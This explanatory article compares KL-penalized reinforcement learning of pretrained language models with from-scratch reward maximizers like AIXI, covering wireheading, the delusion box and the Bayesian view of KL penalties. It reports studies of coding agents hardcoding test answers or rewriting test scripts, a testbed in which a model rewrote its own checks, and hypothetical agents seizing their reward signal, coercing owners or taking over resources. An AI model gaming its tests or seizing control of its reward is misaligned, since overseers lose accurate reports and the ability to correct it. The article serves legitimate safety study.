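# Pretrained priors and KL penalties in language-model reinforcement learning, compared with agents that maximize reward from scratch

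## What is the difference between training from reward alone and fine-tuning a pretrained model?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a machine by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and is adjusted by an algorithm so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. For most of the field's history, researchers trained these systems from scratch. A program learning a video game began by pressing buttons more or less at random, and only the score shaped what it did afterwards. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have already learned to predict an enormous body of human writing before they receive any reward, and developers often add a penalty for moving away from that starting point.

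The classic theory of misaligned AI mostly concerns agents trained from scratch. According to this theory, a capable enough agent will take control of its own reward signal, which has long been known as *wireheading*. Whether this also applies to language models depends on how strongly their pretrained starting point constrains them.

### Policies, rewards and samples

A *policy*, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), so the policy also assigns a probability to every complete text. The *reward* is the score its actions earn. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, gives the example of a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target.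 At first it flips the heater on and off regardless of the temperature. Over many episodes it learns to heat the room when it is cold. An agent like this, which starts with no preference among actions and chooses only by expected reward, is a *from-scratch reward maximizer*.

The thermostat's reward is close to what its owner wants, but in harder tasks the two diverge. The *proxy reward* is the score used in training, and the *true reward* is the outcome the designers want. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) deliberately created this gap in an experiment that trained four open models on hard programming problems. The training reward came from a leaky grader, which a wrong program can pass, plus a small reward for formatting. A strict grader, which is often unavailable outside the laboratory, judged the same programs for auditing only. A program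 that passed the leaky grader but failed the strict one earned proxy reward and no true reward.

In *on-policy* training, a policy learns only from its own attempts. The policy generates some attempts, the grader scores them, and the algorithm makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. In the simplest version, the update follows the average of R(y) ∇ ln π(y) over the policy's attempts y, where R(y) is the reward and ∇ ln π(y) is the direction that would make y more probable. An action that never appears in the attempts adds nothing to this average, however much reward it would have received.

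### Two starting points

The video game Minecraft shows what this means for an agent that begins with near-random actions. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play with an ordinary mouse and keyboard at twenty actions a second. Even when an agent is already facing a tree, collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row. They put the chance of a naive random policy doing this at one in 2^60, or about one in a billion billion, so such a policy could play for years without earning a reward for wood.

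The researchers first trained a model to imitate people, using about 70,000 hours of online gameplay video in which a second model had filled in the missing keystrokes. Without any reward, this model chopped down trees and occasionally made a crafting table, averaging 0.19 per hour of play compared with 5.44 for the human players the team had hired. Reinforcement learning that started from an imitation-trained model then produced agents that craft diamond tools, which takes a proficient human more than 20 minutes and some 24,000 actions.

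The human behaviour a policy had imitated also limited what it could learn from fine-tuning. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that a policy fine-tuned directly from the general imitator did not learn even the prerequisites of a pickaxe, which the researchers attributed to its failure to craft items. A version specialized on the first few minutes of human games, when players reliably make tables and simple tools, did not have this problem.

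Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured the same dependence in language models. They rewarded only outputs that contained one exact film quotation, and estimated the quotation's probability from 10,000 samples before and after training.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
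| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, first taught the quotation | 42.8% | 100.0% |

The models differ in size as well as in starting probability, so the rows don't isolate the effect of starting probability. In a cleaner test, the researchers trained the same models until the quotation had almost vanished from their output, then ran the same reinforcement learning. All four stayed at 0.00%.

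Partial credit can help a model learn behaviour it rarely produces at the start. Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50% when the reward rose with closeness to the quotation. On a competition mathematics problem that another model solved 3.9% of the time, all-or-nothing reward raised the rate to 10.2%, while credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that has a vanishing probability in the starting model. Their success rates support this for rare behaviour, but the evidence is weaker for behaviour suppressed to zero. The suppressed model earned increasing partial credit on the mathematics problem but never gave the right answer in 128 samples. By the same logic, a model that never stumbles on a way to cheat should be unable to learn it from a pass-or-fail reward, unless smaller steps toward it are also rewarded.

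### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model is first *pretrained* to predict the next token in a vast collection of text, most of it from the web. The pretrained model writes fluently but does not answer questions consistently. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it supplies the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and fragments of web pages.

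Next, in *supervised fine-tuning*, the model trains on example requests paired with good responses, using the same next-token prediction as before. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI recipe that later ones followed, used roughly 10,000 examples. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which uses one of two kinds of reward. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and a separate *reward model* learns to predict their choices. Usually, the reward model gives each response a score r, fitted so that the probability of people preferring response 1 to response 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). The language model is then trained to produce responses with higher scores. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program scores the response, for instance by comparing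 a final answer with the known one or by running a test suite on submitted code. Both kinds of reward are proxies for response quality, so a reward model can give high scores to long, confident answers that help nobody, and a test suite can miss an important case.

Two algorithms recur in the experiments. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) uses an extra network to estimate how much better an attempt went than expected. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) has no extra network and instead scores each response against others to the same prompt. Both clip the training signal to limit how far one round of updates can move the model's probabilities, but the total distance from the starting model can still grow round after round.

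How much this last stage changes a model depends partly on how much computation it uses. By Lambert's figures, DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that made RLVR famous, took 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. He describes light fine-tuning like this as *elicitation*, drawing out abilities the pretrained model already has. He doubts that this description fits frontier models, whose developers now use far more computation for reinforcement learning.

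### KL divergence and the price of a rare behaviour

Write π0 for the *base model*, the model as it stands before reinforcement learning, also called the prior or the reference model. (In practice developers usually measure from the supervised fine-tuned version, since that is where reinforcement learning begins.) The standard measure of how far the trained policy π has moved is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

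KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π0(y) )

The sum runs over all possible texts y. The KL divergence is the average, over texts the trained policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between each text's probability under that policy and its probability under the original model. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and its unit is the *nat* when the logarithm is natural. To estimate it, developers sample text from the current policy, compute the text's log-probability under both models, and average the difference.

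KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. *The Role of Entropy in Guiding a Connection Prover* (2021) gives an example with five outcomes. One distribution splits nearly all its probability between two of them (0.50 and 0.47), and the other puts 0.96 on the first alone. The divergence is about 1.5 nats with the split distribution first and about 0.6 with the concentrated one first. Reinforcement learning penalties put the trained policy first, so they penalize it heavily for producing text the base model would hardly ever produce, and rather lightly for no longer producing some of the text the base model would. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the divergence with the data first, which pushes the model to cover everything in the data.

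Penalized training maximizes the expected reward minus β times KL(π‖π0), where β sets how strongly the penalty pulls the policy π toward the base model π0. The optimal policy is the base model reweighted by exponentiated reward, so the penalty can be interpreted as Bayesian inference. The penalty for a single behaviour can be calculated from the definition of the divergence alone.

Suppose the base model shows some behaviour with total probability p, and training confines the policy to it entirely. The cheapest way to do this keeps the relative proportions of all the texts that show the behaviour and multiplies each probability by 1/p, so that they add up to one. Every text the policy can now produce is 1/p times as likely as before, and the average log-ratio is

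KL(π‖π0) = ln(1/p).

If the base model shows a behaviour with probability p, a policy that always shows it has a KL divergence from the base model of at least −ln p nats. The base model conditioned on the behaviour reaches this minimum, and any other such policy adds its own divergence from that conditioned model. The minimum is 2.3 nats for a behaviour that the base model shows one time in ten, 6.9 for one time in a thousand, and 13.8 for one time in a million. The random Minecraft player would need 41.6 nats to make its 60 attack actions certain.

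Going only part of the way is much cheaper. The general formula, which *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) uses in an analysis of rare actions, gives the minimum cost of raising a behaviour's probability from p to q:

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Raising a behaviour's probability from p to 1 requires a KL divergence of ln(1/p) from the pretrained model. For a one-in-a-thousand behaviour, raising the probability to a half requires about 2.8 nats, and raising it to a tenth requires less than 0.4.

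The KL penalty for adopting a behaviour outright grows only logarithmically with its rarity in the base model, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 nats. Suppose β = 0.05, passing a test suite earns one point, and honest attempts earn nothing. Switching entirely to an exploit that the base model uses one time in a thousand then incurs a penalty of 0.35 points but gains almost a full point of reward, so the penalty does not deter it. Some developers use no KL penalty. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from the course that accompanies his book, lists GLM-5 and the Kimi K2 and K3 models among those trained without one. The KL divergence still measures how far such a model has moved from the base model, but the objective does not penalize that movement.

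### Passing weak tests and rewriting them

*Reward hacking* means gaining proxy reward without doing what the designers want. For example, a model can submit wrong code that happens to pass weak tests, or it can rewrite the tests. Rewriting the tests is an example of *reward-channel exploitation*, which means reward hacking that acts on the process that computes or delivers the reward. This is the closest behavior in today's systems to what classic theory predicts.

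*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents hard programming problems in a folder with the visible test cases and the script that ran them, all of which the agents could edit. On 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex hardcoded answers to the test cases in 0.7% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in 2.1%, and neither touched the test files. Google's Gemini CLI hardcoded nothing but altered the test script once, and the program it submitted was correct. So tampering with the grader and failing the task can occur separately. On nine further problems, whose tests reject some valid answers, each of the three agents hardcoded answers in two to four cases (22% to 44%) and never modified the tests. Nine problems is a small sample, and the agents date from 2025.

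To tamper with its evaluation, a model also needs access to it. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers let a model write to its own evaluation code during training, so it could replace the checks in the test function with print statements that always pass. They present this as a testbed for studying the behaviour, not a picture of how companies set up their systems, and note that withholding write permission is generally simpler than treating the model. Published rates of reward hacking often cover both kinds of conduct. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) counted skipped verification steps along with tampering and found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models.

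For an agent trained from scratch to maximize reward, hardcoding an answer and rewriting the grader differ only in how much reward each brings and how soon the agent finds it. A pretrained model also starts with a probability for each. Human programmers frequently write special cases and presumably sabotage their own test suites less often, so rewriting the grader should start out rarer and require more nats of KL divergence to adopt. How much do these starting probabilities limit a model's drift toward either behavior once training rewards it?

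## Why do classic models predict that a reward maximizer will seize its own reward signal?

The classic theory of reward maximizers describes an idealized agent that compares every possible course of action by expected reward, regardless of how likely the agent was to take each one at the start. If one course of action gives the agent lasting control of its own reward, no other can score higher. The standard model of such an agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

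### AIXI

AIXI interacts with an unknown environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. The theory assumes only that some computer program could generate the percepts. AIXI considers every such program q and gives it a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so a 10-bit program starts with eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. Ray Solomonoff devised this weighting, called the *Solomonoff prior*, in the 1960s for predicting sequences. As percepts arrive, AIXI discards the programs that would have produced different ones. Noisy environments need no separate treatment because they are mixtures of deterministic ones, as *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) points out.

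Let h be the history of actions and percepts so far, and let ξ(e | h, a) be the probability of percept e after action a, which is the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs predicting e. AIXI takes the action with the highest value V(h, a), where

V(h, a) = Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) × ( r + maxₐ′ V(hae, a′) )

The value of an action is the reward it should bring now plus the value of the best action afterwards, averaged over what the environment might do. The history hae is h extended by the action and its percept, and V is zero after the last cycle m that counts. Written out in full, the rule alternates between maximizing over the agent's actions and averaging over percepts, which gives it the name *expectimax*:

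maxₐ Σₑ maxₐ Σₑ … maxₐ Σₑ (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(eₜ … eₘ | h, aₜ … aₘ)

Some versions of the formula, such as the one in *Quantum AIXI* (2025), also discount later rewards. With two possible actions per cycle and 20 cycles left, there are about a million action sequences. The formula covers all of them, along with every way of adapting later actions to earlier events.

AIXI defines what maximizing reward would mean without limits on computation. No computer can run it, because no program can carry out its sum over all programs. Hutter and others measure *universal intelligence* as expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI is by definition the upper bound of that measure. Conclusions about AIXI therefore concern the limit that better reward maximizers approach, and we can infer little from them about how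 quickly a particular training method gets there.

### The delusion box

AIXI's designers place the reward outside the agent's reach. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) removes this protection by adding a *delusion box*, a device that sits between the environment and the agent's senses and runs whatever program the agent gives it. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. Each action has one part that acts on the world and another that reprograms the box, and the rest of the world has no access to the box's program.

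An agent that maximizes reward can set the box to report a reward of 1, the maximum, forever. Suppose it assigns probability P to the existence of such a box and expects an average reward of r̄ if a box exists and it behaves honestly. Using the box is worth at least P. Honest behaviour is worth at most P r̄ + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that a world without a box pays the maximum. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

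P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

For an agent that earns 0.5 on average, the threshold is a probability of about 67%. For one that earns 0.9, it is 91%, so an agent that already does well honestly may wait until it is more certain. The argument leaves out how the agent becomes this certain. Ring and Orseau assume in a footnote that it has already explored its environment and that P is as high as needed. They call their results "statements" and "arguments" because not all of them have rigorous proofs.

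They applied the same reasoning to agents with other aims. An agent that seeks a goal defined over its observations also uses the box, because the box can fake those observations. An agent rewarded for predicting its inputs uses the box to feed itself predictable ones. Only an agent that seeks knowledge doesn't use the box, because it would learn nothing about the outside world from false inputs.

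If the environment can also overwrite the agent's code, a reward maximizer that controls its own reward signal can still lose future reward. Ring and Orseau analyse a simplified case in which the only alternative to the original code is a program that always receives zero reward. An optimal agent that has set its reward to the maximum then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. The delusion box can overwrite the reward and leave the other observations unchanged, so the agent can still detect threats to its code.

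One proposed remedy is to define the agent's goals in terms of its model of the world instead of its inputs. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* presents this as the natural way to avoid wireheading, but acknowledges that the approach requires an accurate model.

### Where the reward can go wrong

The delusion box combines every way of interfering with the inputs. Everitt and Hutter (2018) separated them in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*. For each of three training arrangements, they diagrammed everything that affects the reward and asked whether each part could be wrong from the start and whether the agent's actions could change it.

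| Source of the reward | What the agent could corrupt | What could go wrong without corruption |
|---|---|---|
| A function programmed in advance | The reward signal, the function, the agent's observations | A badly specified function, misleading observations |
| A person who gives each reward | The reward signal, the person, what the person sees | A person who rewards bad outcomes under threat, or misjudges what they see |
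| A function learned from human data as the agent acts | The reward signal, the learned function, the data, the agent's observations, the person and what they see | A learned function too simple to capture what people want, answers to leading questions |

The middle column corresponds to reward-channel exploitation, and the right-hand column to other reward hacking. A test suite belongs in the first row. Hardcoding answers exploits a badly specified function, while editing the test script corrupts the function itself.

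Everitt and Hutter's examples are mostly hypothetical. In one, a program that maintains computer systems notices that a variable in memory tracks its reward almost perfectly. It raises the variable, then encrypts the system so nobody can lower it. In another, a household robot whose owner rewards it with a secure remote control holds the owner's vinyl records hostage until it gets the maximum reward.

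They rely on the result that an agent maximizing the sum of its rewards regards any history with the maximum reward at every step as optimal, no matter what corruption produced it. This holds whether a program or a person supplies the reward. Like Hutter, they let the agent choose among all policies that map its past percepts to actions, so its options always include a policy that corrupts the reward.

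Everitt and Hutter also proposed changing the objective to remove part of the incentive to tamper. The agent predicts future observations and scores them with its current reward function, instead of predicting future rewards. It then gains nothing by tampering with the reward function or signal later, although it still gains by tampering with its observations. This requires an explicit world model that the agent can plan with, and they left open how to do it without one. Language models learn from the reward that the training system delivers, so the remedy does not carry over to them directly.

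A highly misaligned agent does not necessarily cause harm right away. Everitt and Hutter proved that an agent's value to its designer is at least the value it achieves by its own standard minus a measure of its misalignment. This is only a lower bound, and they note that weak agents with poor reward functions often do useful work. They expect this to stop as agents get closer to optimal.

### How an agent would come to suspect its reward

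Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent would discover the box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, tried to explain why a capable agent would look for it. Their central claim is that an agent cannot learn from any observation whether a reward is what its designers want or only a message about what they want.

Michael Cohen explained the argument on the Hear This Idea podcast, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays, as a number from 0 to 1, how good the world is. A camera reads the number and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. The agent could believe that reward equals the number on the box (the *distal* model) or the number the camera sees (the *proximal* model). Both models fit all of the agent's past data, because the two numbers have always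 matched.

The paper makes six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent and its situation:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as people do, including hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the proximal model.
4. A test that separates the two models costs little.
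5. Lasting control over the reward is possible for an agent with enough kinds of action available, unless some theoretical argument rules it out.
6. The agent can beat weaker opponents in a contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead to an experiment in which the agent puts a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward follows the paper, which rules out the distal model. The last two assumptions lead to a takeover, because an agent that maximizes what the camera sees gains from anything that makes its control more secure, even if the gain is tiny. Cohen's example is raising the probability of maximum reward over the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* concludes that such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy.

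Whether assumptions 2 and 3 hold depends on how much weight the proximal model has and how far ahead the agent plans. If the model has probability p and N rewards remain, each worth at most 1, a test can gain at most pN. Cohen considers an agent that thinks one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. Testing can then gain at most five billionths of a reward, so the agent shouldn't do it. With a billion rewards ahead, the same test could gain as much as one reward. Under the Solomonoff prior, a hypothesis is a billion times less likely than another if its description is about 30 bits longer.

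Cohen thinks the argument would not apply to a chess program. "Reward comes from winning at chess" is far simpler than a theory that includes the Earth, a computer and a memory cell, and the program has few ways to test the complicated theory by moving pawns. An agent that does general work in the world already has to model computers and cameras, so the proximal model adds little complexity. Cohen also considers letting operators press a button to mark faked rewards as invalid. The agent could then adopt the theory that reward equals what the camera records unless someone presses the button, which fits the evidence just as well.

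The argument depends on its assumptions, and the paper presents no trained system that satisfies them all. The most disputed question is whether training by reward produces an agent that reasons about reward at all. In an interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen concedes that a policy could do some narrow tasks well without working out what it should be doing. He argues that this is impossible for an agent that must master one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each, because it has to guess what earns reward and test its guesses. He thinks economically valuable work often resembles these games.

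### A prior over environments and a prior over actions

In AIXI's formula, the Solomonoff prior assigns probabilities to what the environment will do in response to given actions. It assigns no probability to the actions themselves, which appear only under the maximization signs. Leike (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, gives AIXI in a compact form that makes it easy to compare with penalized fine-tuning:

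AIXI chooses the π that maximizes Σ w(ν) V(π, ν)

Penalized fine-tuning chooses the π that maximizes E[R] − β KL(π‖π0)

Here ν ranges over possible environments, w(ν) is the Solomonoff weight of each, and V(π, ν) is the reward that policy π would collect there. The sum contains no reference policy, so AIXI doesn't favor familiar actions over ones that no person has ever taken. If an unprecedented action has an expected reward of 0.91 points and a familiar one has 0.90, AIXI takes the unprecedented one. Ring and Orseau's agent breaks exact ties by alphabetical order, which is its only preference among actions that doesn't depend on expected reward.

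The fine-tuning objective has a reference policy, π0, but no prior over environments. It takes the reward from the training tasks as given, and any beliefs the model has about the world are implicit in the text that π0 makes likely. With β = 0.05, switching entirely to a behaviour that π0 shows one time in a million incurs a KL penalty of 0.69 points, so a reward gain of 0.01 would be too small to offset it.

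AIXI's lack of a prior over actions doesn't guarantee that it acts freely. The length of a program depends on which *universal machine* (a computer that can run any program) the theory starts from. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that this choice can matter a great deal, although *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) had described AIXI as "essentially uniquely defined".

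Their best-known example is the *dogmatic prior*. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes it, the agent starts with a strong belief that departing from some arbitrary computable policy will bring zero reward forever. If 99.9% of the weight is on worlds that carry out the punishment, departing is worth at most 0.001 of the maximum, so AIXI sticks to the policy as long as it expects more than that from staying. It therefore never finds out whether the threat is real. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the general condition that expected future rewards must not fall too close to zero.

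The same work contains an *indifference prior*, under which every policy is optimal for an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps. The prior uses programs that secretly flip some of the agent's actions before passing them to the environment. Because every pattern of flips is equally represented, no action looks better than any other, and the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

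If a dogmatic prior favoured imitating human writers, AIXI would act much like a pretrained model. But a dogmatic prior and a KL penalty constrain behaviour differently. The dogmatic agent can resist an enormous reward because it assigns almost no probability to receiving it. The KL penalty for a given departure from the pretrained model is fixed, so a large enough reward outweighs it. However, a single forced departure that went unpunished would refute the dogmatic agent's belief that departures are punished, whereas no experience lowers the KL penalty, because the penalty is part of the objective.

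The seizure argument therefore also depends on the prior over environments, which must give reasonable weight to environments where seizing the reward signal yields more reward. Ring and Orseau meet this condition by assuming that P is high enough, and Cohen and colleagues meet it with their third assumption.

### Which steps survive a pretrained start

Everitt and Hutter's result about maximum reward does not depend on where the policy came from. If a training system gives full reward for rewriting the test script, rewriting it maximizes that reward, whether the policy began at random or as a model of human text. Pretraining changes which policies training is likely to reach.

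Pretraining probably makes the proximal model easier to form. A language model has been trained on text about computers, graders and reinforcement learning, so it needs few extra bits to represent the idea that reward comes from a particular file. Cohen's exemption for the chess program is unlikely to apply to language models.

Language-model reinforcement learning does not search over all actions without restriction, but starting from scratch does not by itself make such a search possible either. AIXI can compare all action sequences because it has unlimited computation. A real program that begins with random actions finds almost none of them, just as a random Minecraft player would hardly ever collect its first log. For example, a policy that chose uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce a particular 30-token command for editing a test file with a probability of about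 10⁻¹⁵⁰, or 345 nats from certainty. A pretrained model that wrote the command one time in a thousand would be 6.9 nats from certainty. A pretrained model is thus much less free than AIXI in the actions it can search, but much closer to a working exploit than a random learner.

Free exploration, which lets Cohen's agent choose its experiment, also becomes weaker. In on-policy training, a test can affect the model only if it turns up among the model's own attempts, and a cautious model may never try one. Faulty graders partly make up for this. Whenever a wrong program passes a leaky test suite, the reward differs from what the designers intended, as it does with the sheet of paper, even if the model isn't curious.

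The takeover step in the argument needs a long horizon, largely regardless of whether the agent starts from a pretrained model or from scratch. Reinforcement learning of language models often scores one response or one task at a time, so control that lasts beyond the episode earns no extra reward. Cohen and colleagues discuss this short-sightedness, which they call *myopia*, as one possible defence, along with imitating people. Both have a drawback, since developers want agents that can carry out long projects.

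The horizon also affects how well a KL penalty works. Suppose the penalty coefficient β is 0.05 and the base model would seize its reward signal one time in 10¹⁸. Making the seizure certain then incurs a penalty of about 2.1 points. If the whole episode gives at most one point of reward, seizure is never worth it. If the episode consists of 100 tasks and seizure raises the reward on each from 0.5 to 1, the gain is 50 points for the same penalty, provided the model otherwise writes what the base model would. The penalty has another weakness when the KL divergence is measured from a learned imitator. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024) argues that the imitator cannot rule out simple actions in unfamiliar situations, and that a reward maximizer can exploit the probability the imitator gives them.

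## Why can reinforcement learning with a KL penalty be read as Bayesian inference?

Bayesian inference is a rule for revising probabilities based on evidence. It multiplies the initial probability of each hypothesis (the *prior*) by how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true (the *likelihood*), then rescales the products to add up to one, which gives the *posterior*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that fine-tuning with a KL penalty follows the same rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Their formula describes the policy that training would reach if it worked perfectly, including how often that policy would exploit its reward.

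### Reward alone collapses onto the best text

Without a penalty, training maximizes the expected reward:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y)

The sum runs over all possible texts y, and r(y) is the reward for each. An average can never exceed its largest entry, so the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. As with AIXI, this is true even if that text scores only 0.01 points higher than the next. If several texts tie for the highest score, any division of probability among them is equally good.

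Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse*. They cite earlier work on translation, summarization, story generation, dialogue and code generation in which models trained for reward became less fluent and less varied. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent collapse. Exploration doesn't change the optimum, and even with a perfect reward, a policy that has found the best text would get no more reward from writing anything else.

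Whether collapse is a fault depends on what the model is for. Someone who asks for a translation may want only the best one. Korbak and colleagues reply that the spread of a model's answers shows how uncertain it is, and that combining many answers can improve a lot on the single most probable one. A coding agent needs only one working program, though, and a developer who wants variety could include it in the reward. Collapse also matters for reward hacking because, if an exploit scores even slightly higher than honest work, the optimal unpenalized policy uses only the exploit, however rare it was in the base model.

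### Deriving the penalized optimum

Written out in full, the objective of penalized training is

J_β(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π0(y) )

Both sums average over the policy's own texts, so the penalty can be folded into the reward. Each text then earns

r′(y) = r(y) + β ( ln π0(y) − ln π(y) )

Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, notes that the added term favours texts that are likely under the base model and unlikely under the current policy. As training makes a text more common, its modified reward r′ falls. Ordinary rewards don't change with the policy in this way, which is one reason he looks for a description other than reinforcement learning.

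To find the optimum, define a candidate policy π* by reweighting the base model:

π*(y) = π0(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Here Z = Σ π0(y) exp( r(y)/β ) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof that π* is optimal takes four steps.

1. Take logarithms: ln π*(y) = ln π0(y) + r(y)/β − ln Z.
2. Solve for the reward: r(y) = β ln π*(y) − β ln π0(y) + β ln Z.
3. Substitute this into the objective. The ln π0 terms cancel, which leaves J_β(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).
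4. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree. The objective is therefore highest when π = π*, where it equals β ln Z.

Maximizing reward with a penalty for leaving π0 is thus the same as minimizing the divergence from π*, the *posterior policy*. At the optimum, every text has the same r′, β ln Z, so further training can't improve the policy. A failed answer still gets no reward, but it is so much rarer than in the base model that the added term makes up the difference.

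When β is very large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 for every text, so π* stays close to the base model. As β shrinks toward zero, probability concentrates on the highest-reward texts. π* divides probability among texts tied for the highest reward in proportion to their base-model probabilities, whereas pure reward maximization allows any division.

### Texts as hypotheses, reward as evidence

In the Bayesian reading, each possible text is a hypothesis and π0(y) is its prior probability. The factor exp(r/β) can serve as a likelihood only if it never exceeds 1, so Korbak and colleagues assume that rewards are never positive. This costs nothing when rewards have a maximum, because subtracting the same constant from every reward leaves π* unchanged. They then introduce an event O, for "optimal", whose probability given text y is exp(r(y)/β). Bayes' rule gives

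p(y | O) = π0(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

which is exactly π*. Z is now the overall probability of O, averaged over the base model's texts.

Filtering texts from the base model also produces samples from π*. The filter draws a text y, keeps it with probability exp(r(y)/β), and otherwise discards it and draws again. If a pass earns 0 and a failure earns −1, the filter keeps every pass. It also keeps 37% of the failures when β = 1, and about one in 22,000 when β = 0.1.

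Unlike AIXI's hypotheses, which are about its environment, the hypotheses here are only texts that the model might write. Nothing in π* represents a belief about the environment or about whether the reward measures what the designers want. (Whether a reward can act as evidence about the kind of author a model imitates is a separate question.)

For a language model, nobody can compute Z directly, because it sums over every possible text. Statisticians with the same problem use a bound. Rewriting Z as an average over the texts of any policy π, and using the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), gives

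ln Z ≥ Σ π(y) [ r(y)/β − ln( π(y) / π0(y) ) ] = J_β(π) / β

The right-hand side is the *evidence lower bound*. Raising it brings π closer to the posterior, and the remaining gap is exactly KL(π‖π*). *Variational inference* means choosing a manageable family of distributions and finding the member that raises the bound most. In fine-tuning, the family is every policy the network can represent. The posterior generally lies outside this family, so even a well-trained model only approximates it.

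Korbak and colleagues think the main benefit of this view is that it separates choosing a target policy from training a model to match it. A trained model can therefore exploit its reward for two reasons. The target, which is the posterior policy, may itself exploit the reward, in which case better training makes the problem worse. Or the posterior policy may mostly avoid exploiting the reward, but training has failed to reach it.

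Sampling can approximate the same target without training the agent's model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents whose model weights were treated as inaccessible. The method runs several copies of an agent in parallel, uses a separately trained model to predict each run's reward, and periodically drops unpromising runs and duplicates promising ones. On benchmarks involving online shopping, science experiments and a Minecraft-style crafting game, it beat prompting alone. As the number of runs grew, it also beat GRPO, which changes the weights. If the score can be exploited, selecting a frozen model's runs by score favours exploits, as penalized training does.

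Agents complicate the formula, because the environment produces part of each run. Hwang and colleagues treat the environment's responses as part of the prior. When chance affects the outcome, this posterior favours lucky runs as well as good decisions. Suppose the base model is equally likely to choose a certain reward of 1 or a coin toss that gives 0 or 2. With β = 0.1, the posterior over whole runs favours the coin toss by about 11,000 to 1, almost entirely through tosses that give 2. But the policy cannot influence the coin, and both options are worth 1 on average, so training with the KL penalty would leave it at even odds.

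### From KL-control to language models

The method of maximizing reward minus a KL divergence, called *KL-control*, is older than large language models. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) credits it to a 2006 paper by Emanuel Todorov and a 2012 paper by Kappen, Gómez and Opper that treated optimal control as an inference problem. Hwang and colleagues trace it further back, to 1997 work by Dayan and Hinton. Korbak and colleagues derive their argument from *control as inference*, the general approach that Sergey Levine set out in a 2018 tutorial.

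Natasha Jaques and colleagues applied KL-control to pretrained sequence models in 2017. They called this approach "conservative fine-tuning" and used it to produce valid melodies and molecular structures. They applied it to dialogue in 2019, and the same objective became standard in RLHF.

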